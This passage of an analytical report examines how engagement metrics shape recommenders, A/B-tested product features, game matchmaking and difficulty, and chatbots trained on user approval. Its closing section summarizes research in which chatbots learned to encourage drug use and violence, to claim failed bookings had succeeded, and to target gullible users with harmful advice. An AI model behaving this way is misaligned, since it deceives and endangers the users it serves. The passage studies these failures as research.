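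Counterfactual bots can't rule out that a recommender changed a viewer's preferences, though, because a bot has no preferences to change. Suppose a recommender had gradually taught a viewer to like angry commentary, and the viewer now searches for it. The bot that copies the viewer would watch a lot of angry commentary, the bot that follows recommendations might watch less, and auditors would attribute the difference to the viewer's own demand. The bots measure what a recommender offers for a given history, but not how that history came about. They also reveal little about compulsive use, because a bot doesn't struggle to stop watching.

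### What outsiders cannot see

To show that a deployed recommender learned to shift preferences, a researcher would need three things that firms normally keep private. One is a log of what the system showed, what it could have shown instead, and how probable each choice was. A person's viewing history contains only the items the system chose, so a researcher can't tell from it whether the system held back a better video.

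Companies also keep the details of their reward functions private. Published papers list the components but often omit the weights or the time horizon, such as the value of N in YouTube's "N days" or the length of LinkedIn's look-ahead window. Without them, an outsider can't calculate whether a sequence that loses clicks now and gains them later would have increased the total reward. If the reward never favored waiting, an apparent pattern of withholding probably has another cause.

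Most importantly, outsiders can't run the recommender that the same training would have produced with a different reward or horizon. Bots and surveys can only examine the recommender the firm is using. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a route to data from very large platforms, which could help them get logs. But logs from one recommender don't show how the same people would have developed under another, unless the firm randomized its recommendations enough for researchers to estimate it.

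A firm could test whether recommenders change what people want by randomly assigning users to a myopic recommender or a long-horizon one for six months, with the same videos available to both, as YouTube did for three weeks. It would then give everyone the same neutral feed and compare what the two groups chose. If their choices still differed, the recommenders had probably changed what people wanted. The firm could check its logs to see whether the long-horizon system had given up engagement early on to bring about the change, and interview users to find out whether they were content with it. None of the live tests described here ends with a common feed, so they can't distinguish a change in what people want from a change in what they are shown.

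Court exhibits and regulators' findings can reveal internal documents that no researcher could obtain. An email in which staff discuss the addictive effect of autoplay is evidence about a designed tactic. A launch report showing that a feature was kept because it raised time in the app is evidence about a selected tactic. To show that a system learned a tactic, an exhibit would have to include the training objective, the sequences the system produced, and a comparison with the results of training on another objective.

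## Can A/B testing build compulsive features that nobody planned?

Launch reports usually include the results of A/B tests, which software firms use to decide which changes to keep. Suppose a team at a video app wants a cleaner screen and proposes hiding the phone's clock while a video plays. The software randomly splits a million users into two equal groups, A, which keeps the clock, and B, which loses it. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the missing clock.

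After two weeks, group A has averaged 30.0 minutes a day and group B 30.2. If daily use varies between people with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, the standard error of the difference is

40 × √(2/500,000) = 0.08 minutes,

so the gap is 2.5 standard errors. If the clock made no difference, a gap that large would turn up only about 1% of the time. The team then checks its guardrail metrics, which are measures that a launch must not make worse, such as crashes or complaints. If those look fine, everyone gets the new screen, and it becomes version A in the next test.

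Nobody had to know why group B watched more. The cleaner screen may have been more pleasant, or people may have lost track of the time. Kohavi (2016), in slides about experiments at Microsoft, warns that a test shows which version won but not why. His example is James Lind's famous scurvy experiment, which takes up two pages of Lind's 559-page treatise. The rest covers other treatments, including bloodletting and rubbing the belly with warm olive oil.

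### Variation and selection

Repeated A/B testing resembles natural selection. The variants differ, the metric determines which ones survive, and each survivor is the starting point for the next round. This is an outer loop like the one Krueger and colleagues added to their learners, but it usually compares product versions. It can also compare whole models, as when OpenAI tested GPT-4o on users.

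Repeated rounds of selection can build a combination of features that no one proposed. After hiding the clock, the video app might test removing the progress bar, and later test a shorter pause between videos. Each team could have an innocent reason for its proposal, but together the three changes would leave viewers with no sense of time and no natural place to stop. Such a combination comes closer to passing the novelty test than a single selected feature, which fails it.

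Sometimes the variation is an accident. Kohavi (2012) describes a bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, presumably in part because people who hadn't found an answer searched again. Bing used both measures, among others, to judge its progress, so a rule of automatically shipping whatever raised them would have kept the bug.

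Firms know about this problem and try to choose metrics that don't reward such variants. They often combine several measures into an overall evaluation criterion, the score that determines which variant wins. According to *Introduction and Motivation*, a textbook chapter on controlled experiments, Bing weighs revenue against measures of user experience such as sessions per user, because revenue alone could lead it to fill the site with ads. In an example from Microsoft's *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (2013), extra links inside ads raised revenue but worsened user metrics, so the feature did not meet the criterion as tested. These metrics protect users only against harms that the firm has thought to measure and can detect.

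### What selection for time spent brings with it

Selecting for one effect also selects for anything correlated with it. Suppose a firm tests 1,000 variants and ships the 100 that raise time spent the most. Each variant also affects regretted use, meaning time that users later wish they had spent differently, but the firm doesn't measure that effect. We can express both effects in standard deviations across the variants, with the average variant at zero.

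If the effects on time spent follow a normal distribution, the best tenth starts 1.282 standard deviations above the average. The mean of that tenth is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off divided by the share selected:

0.1755 / 0.1 = 1.755.

If the two effects have a correlation of 0.3, the shipped variants raise regretted use by an average of

0.3 × 1.755 ≈ 0.53 standard deviations.

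Suppose one standard deviation is 10 seconds a day for time spent and 5 seconds a day for regretted use. If the effects simply add up, the 100 shipped variants increase daily use by about 29 minutes and regretted use by about 4.4 minutes. Each launch adds only a few seconds of regretted use on average, so none looks alarming on its own. If both effects are jointly normal, about 29% of the shipped variants actually reduce regretted use.

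The calculation assumes that the tests measure time spent without error. In practice some variants win by luck, which weakens selection on time spent and on everything correlated with it. If random error has as much variance as the real effects, the average increase in regretted use is multiplied by √½, which reduces it to about 0.37 standard deviations. If the error has three times as much variance as the real effects, the increase falls to about 0.26.

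The correlation of 0.3 is also an assumption. If variants raise time spent mostly by improving the content, the correlation could be negative, and the same procedure would reduce regret. Cunningham and colleagues report that many participants in their workshop had found negative correlations between quality scores and engagement, which makes a positive correlation between engagement and regret plausible. But their evidence concerns items in a feed rather than product features, and people don't regret everything that a platform scores as low quality.

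A firm could add a survey question about regret to every test, but one feature's effect on the answers would usually be too small to detect. The firm would need answers from about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. An internal Facebook document quoted by Cunningham and colleagues calls sentiment metrics "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions." The firm automatically records time spent for every user, so it can detect much smaller changes in that measure.

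### What a two-week test misses

Launch tests typically last one or two weeks, while some of the harm from a compulsive feature takes months to appear. Suppose a feature makes each remaining user spend 1% more time but also drives away an extra 0.1% of users each week. After two weeks, total time is still up by about 0.8%, so the feature passes the test. The gain disappears after about ten weeks, and after a year total time is down by 4.1%.

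Real tests have produced similar reversals. Cunningham and colleagues cite a YouTube experiment that demoted videos classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. If the test had ended at three weeks, its results would have supported leaving the trashy videos in place. The reversal took far longer to appear in Facebook's test of removing quality terms from the ranking.

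A longer test corrects this only when users respond by using the product less or leaving it. Like a longer training horizon, it can also favour features that slowly build a habit. Regret can grow without any effect on use, because people may keep checking an app they wish they could stop using.

### Google measures what users learn

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured slow changes in how people respond to ads. People can learn to ignore ads (ads blindness) or to pay more attention to them (ads sightedness). This learning was hard to measure because a new ad layout also changes clicking directly, and the direct effect is often much larger and varies with the season and with other changes to the site.

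They solved this by adding a second phase to the experiment. One fixed group of browsers gets version B for about three months while another gets version A, and then both get A. Since both groups now get the same version, any remaining difference in clicking must come from what users in the first group learned under B. To follow the learning as it happens, they also show B each day to a fresh random set of browsers that almost always get A. Comparing these with browsers that have had B for weeks isolates the effect of experience, because both groups get B that day.

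In ten experiments that changed the number or ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. The full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), found that the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked drove this change. Google used the results to build a criterion that predicts long-term effects from short-term measures. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited users and the business.

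The case shows that a firm can discover that its short tests are misleading and change course. It is less reassuring about compulsive features, because ads blindness costs Google money, so measuring it brought the firm's interests closer to its users'. The same method could detect a habit formed by hiding the clock, since group B would keep watching more after the clock returned. But a firm that judges launches by time spent would count that habit as a benefit. Hohnhold and colleagues also found the effects of interface changes much harder to model than those of ad quality, and hiding a clock is an interface change.

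Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, used a similar design to test how closely LinkedIn should space its ads. Their starting point was the identity

revenue = sessions × ads per session × clicks per ad × revenue per click.

If a site shows 20% more ads, revenue at first rises by up to 20%. If users then learn to click on 10% fewer of them and visit 8% less often, revenue falls to 1.2 × 0.9 × 0.92 ≈ 0.99 of its original level.

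LinkedIn's experiment didn't produce such a large reversal. The team varied the minimum gap between ads from three to nine posts, with about a million members in each fixed-gap group. After three months, users' learning had changed ad clicks and revenue in the expected direction, but by much less than the immediate effect of showing more or fewer ads. There was no measurable long-term effect on total interactions with ordinary posts. However, most of the long-term effects were still developing, and they were largest among less active members, who contribute little to the totals. A short test would have predicted the long-term effects fairly well for the typical daily user, but less well for people who seldom visit.

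Notification experiments also show that sending more notifications doesn't always increase use. In a production experiment, *Should I send this notification?* (2022) found that a higher limit on notifications slightly increased the number of daily users, while the number of people the app could still reach by notification tended to fall, though not significantly. A learned filter that accounted for later effects sent fewer notifications, and both the open rate and the number of daily users rose. Meta (2022) reported that when Instagram, like Facebook, began choosing notifications by the difference each was likely to make, volume fall was substantial and engagement didn't decline. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that making notifications less repetitive also cut volume and raised the click rate. Selection on engagement can therefore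 remove an irritating feature if the irritation eventually reduces the metric.

### Publishers adapt to the ranking

A second selection process occurs among the people who make the content, because they copy what does well. Suppose a video maker splits a story in two because it is too long. Viewers of the first part ask about the ending in the comments, the ranking promotes the video because of those comments, and other makers start withholding their endings too. The tactic spreads among makers even though the platform never tested it. Facebook had a ranking term that demoted clickbait, which often withholds the point of a story, so publishers had evidently found such tactics worthwhile. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2019 Facebook analysis of large pages aimed at African American, Christian and Native American users. Administrators in Kosovo and Macedonia ran a substantial share of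 the most popular ones, mainly by reposting content that had already attracted high engagement.

An ordinary A/B test can't measure this adaptation because publishers respond to the ranking that most users get, and their new posts reach both the test group and the comparison group. Hohnhold and colleagues list the reactions of advertisers and publishers among the effects that experiments miss when they randomize users.

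Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed is the best-documented case. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to describe how the company began to favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as a way to improve well-being and said he expected time on Facebook to fall. Staff also hoped it would reverse a decline in comments and other engagement. An internal points system gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30, then multiplied the points based on how closely the people involved were connected.

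Without the multipliers, a holiday photo with 200 likes and two significant comments earns 260 points, while a provocative post with 20 likes and 20 significant comments earns 620, even if every comment attacks the author. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while news videos and articles on self-care and animals did poorly. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook researchers that the change had led it to shift from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

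These accounts come from people with an interest in blaming the algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and the political parties may have been excusing their own choices. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like it existed. Without a comparable country that kept the old ranking, nobody can say how much of the shift the new ranking caused. Still, publishers and political parties in several countries described the same mechanism, and Facebook's own data scientists reached a similar conclusion.

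The company's user experiments suggested milder effects. Cunningham and colleagues report that the new ranking raised the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5% in a 2018 test, and that a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group kept on the old one for six months. Yet in repeated Facebook surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. Publishers' adaptation could explain both findings, because users kept on the old ranking would also have had angrier posts to choose from. Other changes at Facebook could also explain the decline.

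The case is good evidence that a ranking change can encourage tactics its designers didn't intend, but weaker evidence of compulsion. Time spent on Facebook fell, as the company had predicted. Tests in August 2018 found that the change slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Outrage may have drawn people into arguments they later regretted, but the documents don't measure that.

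### How blind is the selection?

Unlike genetic mutations, which arise without regard to their usefulness, product variants mostly come from people who expect them to work. The history of dark patterns, which are interfaces that lead people into choices they might not otherwise make, shows how deliberate this process can be. Shops had long used deceptive sales tactics, and behavioural economists had catalogued the biases that make people predictable. "Growth hackers", who combine design, programming and marketing to expand a product's use, drew on both and tuned the details with A/B tests. Someone who puts a fake countdown timer on a shopping site knows that it creates false urgency, and uses the test only to decide whether it should start at 5 minutes or 15.

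Teams test other variants with less idea of why one might do better. A Google team once tested 41 shades of blue, and a test like that can pick out a winner without anyone knowing why it won. A team might similarly find that a smaller "Sponsored" label gets more clicks on ads, and ship it as a tidier design without asking whether people were mistaking ads for search results. Google did change its labels in a way that made ads harder to tell apart from search results, then withdrew the design after a public backlash.

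The number of tests also makes it hard to understand why each change worked. Platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests every day, according to Collis in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. They keep a holdout group of users away from the changes to measure the combined long-term effect. A holdout can show that a year of launches increased use, but not which launches did so by exploiting a weakness in users. Somebody would have to investigate individual winning changes to find out, and a team with a good result has little reason to do so.

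A company can also keep a feature after learning about its harmful effects. A former Facebook employee told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how its 2018 change might backfire. By April 2019, a data scientist was proposing to limit posts that had travelled through long chains of resharing, because publishers and political operatives said they relied on negativity to get distribution. Staff then identified the part of the formula that promoted posts that people further down the chain were likely to share or comment on. Early tests showed that weakening it for civic and health content reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

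When Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, proposed extending the fix, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but resisted a broad launch. She recorded his condition in an internal memo: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The effect had been unplanned in 2018, but by 2020 the company knew the mechanism, had a partial remedy, and chose to keep the feature elsewhere.

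## How do games choose opponents and difficulty to keep people playing?

After an A/B test, a company usually gives everyone the same version of a product. An online game can also adjust to each player by choosing the opponent for their next match or the difficulty of their next level. Both choices change the player's chance of winning, and the game records who comes back afterwards.

Games usually choose opponents through skill-based matchmaking, which pairs people of similar ability. The game keeps a rating for each player and updates it after every match, changing it more when the result was unlikely. Activision's *Matchmaking Series* (2024) describes the version used in the shooter *Call of Duty*. That system prioritizes connection quality and short waits. It looks for players within a narrow range of skill and widens the range as the search goes on. It then splits the group into teams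 whose total skill is as equal as possible.

### Matching players so that they don't leave

Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, questioned whether fair matches are the best way to keep people playing. Most of them worked at the publisher Electronic Arts (EA). Their alternative, engagement-optimized matchmaking, minimizes churn risk, the chance that a player stops playing for a set period after a match. In one popular EA game, the share of players who stayed away for seven days varied with their last three results (W for a win, L for a loss, D for a draw, with the latest result last):

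| Last three results | Churn risk |
|---|---|
| DLW, LLW, LDW, DDD | 2.6–2.7% |
| WWW | 3.7% |
| DLL, LWL, LDL | 4.6–4.7% |
| WWL | 4.9% |
| LLL | 5.1% |

These averages don't prove that losing made anyone leave. People who lose three times in a row may be weaker players who would have left anyway.

For every possible pair, a rating model estimates the chance of each result, and a churn model estimates each player's risk after that result. The cost of a pair is the sum, over all results, of

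chance of the result × (first player's risk after it + second player's risk after it).

A solver then gives every player exactly one opponent, choosing the pairs with the lowest total weight. Mathematicians call this a minimum-weight perfect matching. The number of possible pairings grows from three for four players to 945 for ten, so large pools need an efficient algorithm.

Suppose Ravi and Sofia are strong players who have each just lost twice, and Tom and Uma are weaker players who have each just won twice. There are no draws, players of equal skill each win half the time, and a strong player beats a weaker one 80% of the time. In the table, Ravi and Sofia each have a risk of quitting of about 2.65% if they win the next game and 5.1% if they lose it. For Tom and Uma, the risk is 3.7% after a win and 4.9% after a loss.

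Skill-based matchmaking pairs Ravi with Sofia, at a cost of 2.65 + 5.1 = 7.75, and Tom with Uma, at a cost of 3.7 + 4.9 = 8.6. The total is 16.35. If Ravi plays Tom instead, the cost is

0.8 × (2.65 + 4.9) + 0.2 × (5.1 + 3.7) = 7.8.

Sofia against Uma adds the same amount, so the total falls to 15.6. Swapping Tom and Uma gives the same total, so the solver would choose either lopsided arrangement. But if the strong players had the two wins and the weaker players had the two losses, lopsided matches would total 17.1, and the solver would pair players of equal skill.

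A strong player on a losing streak therefore tends to get an easy match, while one on a winning streak gets an even match. Over an evening, this could produce a sequence of losses and well-timed wins, although nobody wrote a rule for it. The sequence would be a learned tactic rather than a selected one, because no team tested "an easy win after two losses" as an option. It would only partly pass the novelty test, because the designers chose recent results as an input to the churn model and already knew that losing streaks went with higher churn.

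### How strong is the evidence for it?

Chen and colleagues tested their method in a simulation based on 36.9 million one-on-one matches played by 1.68 million people in the first half of 2016. They defined churn as not playing another such match within eight hours. Their model predicted churn from each player's last ten results, the goal differences, the gaps between matches and how much the player had played recently. In each round, the simulation drew a pool of 100 to 500 players, paired them, and used the models' own probabilities to decide who won and who left.

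In a pool of 500 players, engagement-optimized matchmaking kept an average of 261.2 per round. Random pairing kept 259.7, skill-based matchmaking kept 259.2, and a method designed to maximize churn kept 258.2. Engagement-optimized matchmaking kept 0.3% to 0.9% more players than skill-based matchmaking in the four larger pools, but 1.2% fewer in the pool of 100. That result is puzzling because, in theory, the method has the lowest expected churn in any pool. Chen and colleagues suggest that chance matters more in small pools, but averaging over 10,000 rounds should have removed most of its effect.

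They also calculate that an average lead of 0.7% would grow to 15% over 20 matches, since 1.007²⁰ ≈ 1.15. This is an extrapolation, because the simulation never followed a player from one match to the next. It also used the same churn model to choose the pairs and to decide who left, so the test shows that the solver can exploit the model's predictions, but not that real players would have stayed.

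Players counted as having "churned" after eight hours without a match, which may only mean they went to sleep, so about half of each pool churned under every method. Minimizing this kind of churn is more like getting a player to start one more match that night than keeping a dissatisfied customer.

### Planning several matches ahead

Chen and colleagues' solver considers only the next match, while *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games* (2022) plans over a whole series. Its simplest case has two skill levels, and players leave only after a losing streak. The best policy finds high-skilled players who are one loss from leaving and pairs as many of them as possible with low-skilled players who are not. When there are too many low-skilled players, it sometimes gives high-skilled players opponents who are themselves at risk of leaving.

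In an example in the online appendix, Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei assume that high-skilled players beat low-skilled ones 80% of the time, and that people leave with probability 0.2 after two losses in a row and 0.5 after three. A strong player who has already lost twice has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance of leaving after an even match. Matching them with a weaker player, who will usually lose, cuts that chance to 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. If the weaker player had no recent losses, one defeat won't make them leave, but it starts a losing streak that could do so later. Only a matchmaking system that optimizes over many matches balances this later risk against the risk of the strong player leaving now.

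INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing, Study Finds* (2026) reports that an analysis of 5.4 million matches from the chess site Lichess found 4 to 6% more engagement under the optimized policy than under skill-based matchmaking. Under some theoretical conditions, the gain reached 50%. These figures come from a model fitted to past matches, not from a live test on Lichess. *Dynamic Balancing and Matchmaking in Competitive Live-Service Games* (2026) extends the problem to a platform that also adjusts the strength of characters and must learn the effects of its adjustments from match results.

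### Making a game easier or harder

A single-player game can change its difficulty in response to how the player is doing, which is called dynamic difficulty adjustment. Designers often write rules for this, such as making the game easier when a player seems frustrated. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017) replaces such rules with the single objective of keeping the player in the game for as long as possible. It represents progress through the levels as a graph whose links carry probabilities, such as the chance of passing a level or giving up. The system adjusts difficulty to change those probabilities and maximize the expected time before the player leaves the game.

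A small example shows what this objective can produce. Suppose a game can set a player's chance of winning each attempt, w, at 0.1 (hard) or 0.9 (easy). The player leaves with probability 0.05 after a win and 0.2 after a loss. If the player can expect V attempts from the next level onwards, the expected number from the current level onwards is

(1 + 0.95wV) / (1 − 0.8(1 − w)).

On the last level V is zero, so the hard setting yields 3.6 attempts and the easy one 1.1. Working backwards, the hard setting is also better on the second-last level, by 4.8 attempts to 4.4. The easy setting is better on the third-last level, by 5.5 to 5.2, and on every earlier level. In a ten-level game, the optimizer would therefore make the first eight levels easy and the last two hard. No designer has to suggest this pattern. It arises because the game is running out of new levels and the objective counts a tenth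 attempt at the last level the same as a first attempt at a new one.

EA used the graph method in several of its games, and the paper reports that it increased engagement by 9% at best, with a neutral effect on revenue.

*Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) describes a randomized test in a free-to-play puzzle game similar to *Candy Crush Saga*. The company ran the test on 330,000 players who had passed level 20 and then played fewer than 20 rounds in a week. For the treated group, the game made puzzles easier by raising the chance that pieces of the same colour would appear together. The increase was 20% for the more active players and up to 100% for those who had hardly played. The game recalculated each treated player's difficulty every midnight.

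On the first day, treated players passed an average of 1.5 new levels and played 6.8 rounds, compared with 0.8 levels and 5.6 rounds in the control group. The next day, 32.2% of treated players returned, compared with 29.5% of the control group. Within a month, treated players had played about ten more rounds each than control players, and Ascarza and colleagues estimated that engagement rose by about 20% overall.

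The company had expected an easier game to reduce spending, because players buy extras to get through hard levels. Treated players were less likely to use extras in any given round (2.0% of rounds, compared with 2.3%), but they played more rounds and spent more money overall, even on the first day. They were also more likely to pay at "gates", where players must wait five days before trying new levels unless they spend about a dollar. Treated players paid real money in 0.124% of the rounds they played while at a gate, compared with 0.105% for the control group.

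Ascarza and colleagues argue that spending rose because making progress increases the desire to continue. But players might also have paid to get past a gate simply because they enjoyed the game more, and the data contain no ratings that could distinguish the two explanations. People designed both the difficulty rule and the gates, but the company didn't expect the combination to raise spending. If it kept the policy because revenue rose, the combination would be a selected tactic.

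Mobile Dev Memo's *Getting ML-Based App Personalization Right* describes another field experiment, which assigned new players to already active teams if they seemed likely to become engaged. Rounds played rose by 12% and revenue per new user by 3%, but less engaged communities became even less engaged.

### What do companies actually use?

The difficulty experiments took place in live games, but the matchmaking papers describe methods and simulations. They don't show that any publisher uses engagement-optimized matchmaking.

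Patents don't establish that either, because a firm can patent an idea without building it. In October 2017 Activision received a patent on using matchmaking to encourage purchases. *Activision patents matchmaking tech that can push players to buy upgrades* (Wawro, 2017) explains that the system could match a junior player with an expert to encourage the junior to buy in-game items. Kotaku Australia's *Activision Patents Matchmaking That Encourages Players To Buy Microtransactions* quotes another part of the patent, about placing someone who has bought a weapon in a match where that weapon is highly effective.

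Activision said that a research team working independently of its studios filed the patent in 2015 and that no game used it (Gwaltney, 2017, *Activision Patent Encourages Microtransaction Spending Through Matchmaking*). A community manager at Bungie, the studio behind *Destiny 2*, also said that none of it was in that game. If a company did build this system, it would be a designed tactic, because the patent states the system's purpose.

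Activision's later tests are better evidence of what it does. In early 2024, it loosened skill-based matchmaking for half of the North American players of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III*. After a month, the most skilled 10% of players returned more often, but the other 90% were significantly less likely to return within 14 days. CharlieIntel's *Activision explains why skill-based matchmaking remains in Call of Duty* puts the drop for low- and mid-skilled players at more than one percentage point. When Activision tried stricter matching, 90% of players quit fewer matches, but it didn't adopt stricter matching generally because the results were worse for highly skilled players.

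Skill-based matchmaking can also be optimized for engagement. Activision uses A/B tests to choose how strictly to match players by skill, and one of its measures is whether players come back. But its published description of the matchmaker doesn't include any prediction of who is about to leave or any adjustment based on who has bought something.

Players can't tell from their own results which of the two systems is matching them. In ordinary skill-based matchmaking, losses lower a player's rating, so easier opponents tend to follow. Streaks also arise by chance. Activision points out that in any five perfectly even matches, about 3% of players lose all five. Over 50 such matches, a player has about a 55% chance of losing five in a row at some point.

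In August 2025, players suspected that *Marvel Rivals*, a team shooter from the Chinese company NetEase, used engagement-optimized matchmaking (EOMM). According to PCGamesN, the game's lead combat designer said that it "does not use EOMM" and that teamwork and other factors can affect results as well as individual skill. His statement is evidence, but outsiders can't check it without the matchmaker's objective and logs.

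Some of the suspicion is based on a misleading quotation. Endless Mode's *Marvel Rivals Devs Promise To Explain Matchmaking System After Player Backlash* quotes Chen and colleagues as saying that skill-based matchmaking is the worst method for engagement. They said this only of a hypothetical case in which a player's risk of quitting depends only on the next result, and a draw carries a higher risk than the average of a win and a loss. If a draw carries a lower risk than that average, they prove that skill-based matchmaking is the best method. In the EA game they studied, about 20% of matches ended in draws whatever the skill gap, so neither case fits it well.

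### Are people staying because they enjoy it?

A well-matched game may simply be more fun. Activision found that one-sided defeats and quitting during a match are both associated with lower "fun" scores in player surveys. If closer matches lead to fewer one-sided defeats, players have a good reason to come back. Making a puzzle easier can likewise remove frustration without exploiting anyone.

This defence is weaker for engagement-optimized matchmaking, because giving one player an easy win means giving another a hard loss. Continuing to play is also an imperfect sign of enjoyment. In the EA table, churn was lower after two losses followed by a win than after three wins. Three easy wins may be dull, or a win after two losses may bring relief that makes it hard to stop. The second explanation would be closer to how variable rewards keep people playing.

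Activision acknowledges that it has no direct measure of fun and relies on surveys, match results, quitting and continued play. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier matchmaking method, developed for *Ghost Recon Online*, that learned from players' ratings of their enjoyment after each match. A publisher could use this kind of method in some regions and a churn-minimizing one in others, so that the two groups wouldn't play each other. It could ask people at the start of a session when they planned to stop, and the next day whether they were glad they had played as long as they did. If people played longer and were still glad of it the next day, that would support the explanation that they played more because they enjoyed the matches more. If players under the churn-minimizing system played past their planned stopping time more often and regretted it more, better matches probably wouldn't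 explain the extra play.

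## Do language models learn to manipulate when trained on user approval?

Enjoyment ratings are more reliable than playing time for judging whether people liked a game, but a system trained on ratings can raise them without improving its service. A chatbot can earn a thumbs-up by giving good advice, but also by flattering the user or hiding a mistake. *Feedback gaming* means winning approval by influencing the person who gives it instead of serving that person better.

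Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models learn to manipulate users when trained on their feedback. They prefer the term "gaming" to "tampering" because tampering suggests a deeper and more lasting change in the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender changed what its users clicked on, whereas a chatbot can game feedback by exploiting how people give ratings, without changing their preferences.

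Developers usually pay annotators to rate a model's replies, and the model generally has no information about the annotator. Feedback from users is free and reflects what customers like. But when users give the ratings, the model may have information about the rater from a long conversation or from notes on earlier ones.

### How the training worked

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and a second language model, prompted to take the user's perspective, rated every reply from 1 to 10. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They then updated the chatbot to make replies like the thumbs-up examples more likely and replies like the thumbs-down examples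 less likely, and used the updated version in the next round.

The chatbot had no manipulative replies to copy and explored only through random variation in its own wording. Suppose a user asks about having one cigarette, and long, sympathetic replies get better ratings than firm advice against it. The next version of the chatbot will be more sympathetic on average, and a few of its replies will go further by calling one cigarette understandable. If those get the best ratings, later rounds of training can lead to open encouragement, which the original chatbot would almost never have produced.

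Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of training models on ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this training makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users even when they are wrong, when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the model's high-scoring replies. For example, if a model accepts a false claim in 20% of its replies but in 35% of its best-rated ones, training on the best-rated ones will make it more sycophantic. If the share among the best-rated replies were 10%, the same training would reduce sycophancy. In the paper's experiments, this imbalance predicted whether models became more or less sycophantic.

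### Four settings where gaming might pay

Williams and colleagues built four settings in which they expected harmful behaviour to emerge. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations. No run used the same one twice, so the chatbot had to learn strategies that worked on new users.

In *therapy talk*, users describe a problem such as gambling, drinking or violent anger, and reward the chatbot for supporting what they are tempted to do. In *booking*, the chatbot tries to reserve a flight, hotel, table or event ticket, but the booking tool always fails. Users can't see the failure and tend to give a poor rating if the chatbot admits it. In *advice on actions*, users are unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as gambling or skipping medication. Those who go ahead have a good experience and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. In *politics*,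 users ask questions that hint at their own views.

The average ratings changed as follows when all the users rewarded harmful behaviour:

| Setting | Before training | After training | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 4.30 | 8.61 | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking | 2.91 | 8.28 | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Advice on actions | 8.35 | 9.50 | To leave out risks and encourage the action |
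| Politics | 6.76 | 9.62 | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The ratings measure how well the chatbot pleased its simulated users. The experimenters measured harm mostly by using another model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge. Before training, the chatbot was almost entirely harmless, except sometimes when giving advice on actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. One trained chatbot told a cook who had survived an overdose that taking a little heroin before a food critic's visit was a great idea. In the booking setting, the chatbot announced successful reservations despite receiving error messages that included an instruction not to give false information.

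The pattern also appeared in three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Training only on the best conversations instead gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. Some of the behaviour carried over to new settings. The chatbot trained to give advice on actions also lied about bookings, although it had never trained on them, and its average rating in those conversations was 7.68.

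### Singling out the exploitable users

Not everyone rewards harmful replies, especially in therapy, where many people would prefer an honest answer. Williams and colleagues therefore ran versions of the therapy conversations in which only some users were "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval. The chatbot received notes about each user, similar to the memory in some commercial chatbots. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

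Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. One example uses two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who has shouted at his staff and his wife. The versions differ only in the character traits given in the notes. The chatbot offered the independent Mateo help with managing his anger, and told the gullible one that his family and staff were to blame.

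The average ratings in therapy talk also show how the chatbots' behaviour diverged:

| Chatbot | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained with all users gameable | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2% gameable | 6.50 | 7.14 |

A chatbot trained only on gameable users offends everyone else, while one trained on the mixture does better with both groups. A blog post that shares its title with the paper *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* reports that the number of gameable users hardly affected how much harmful behaviour they received. But the chatbot appears to have exploited them less fully when they were rare, since the rating was lower, at 6.50.

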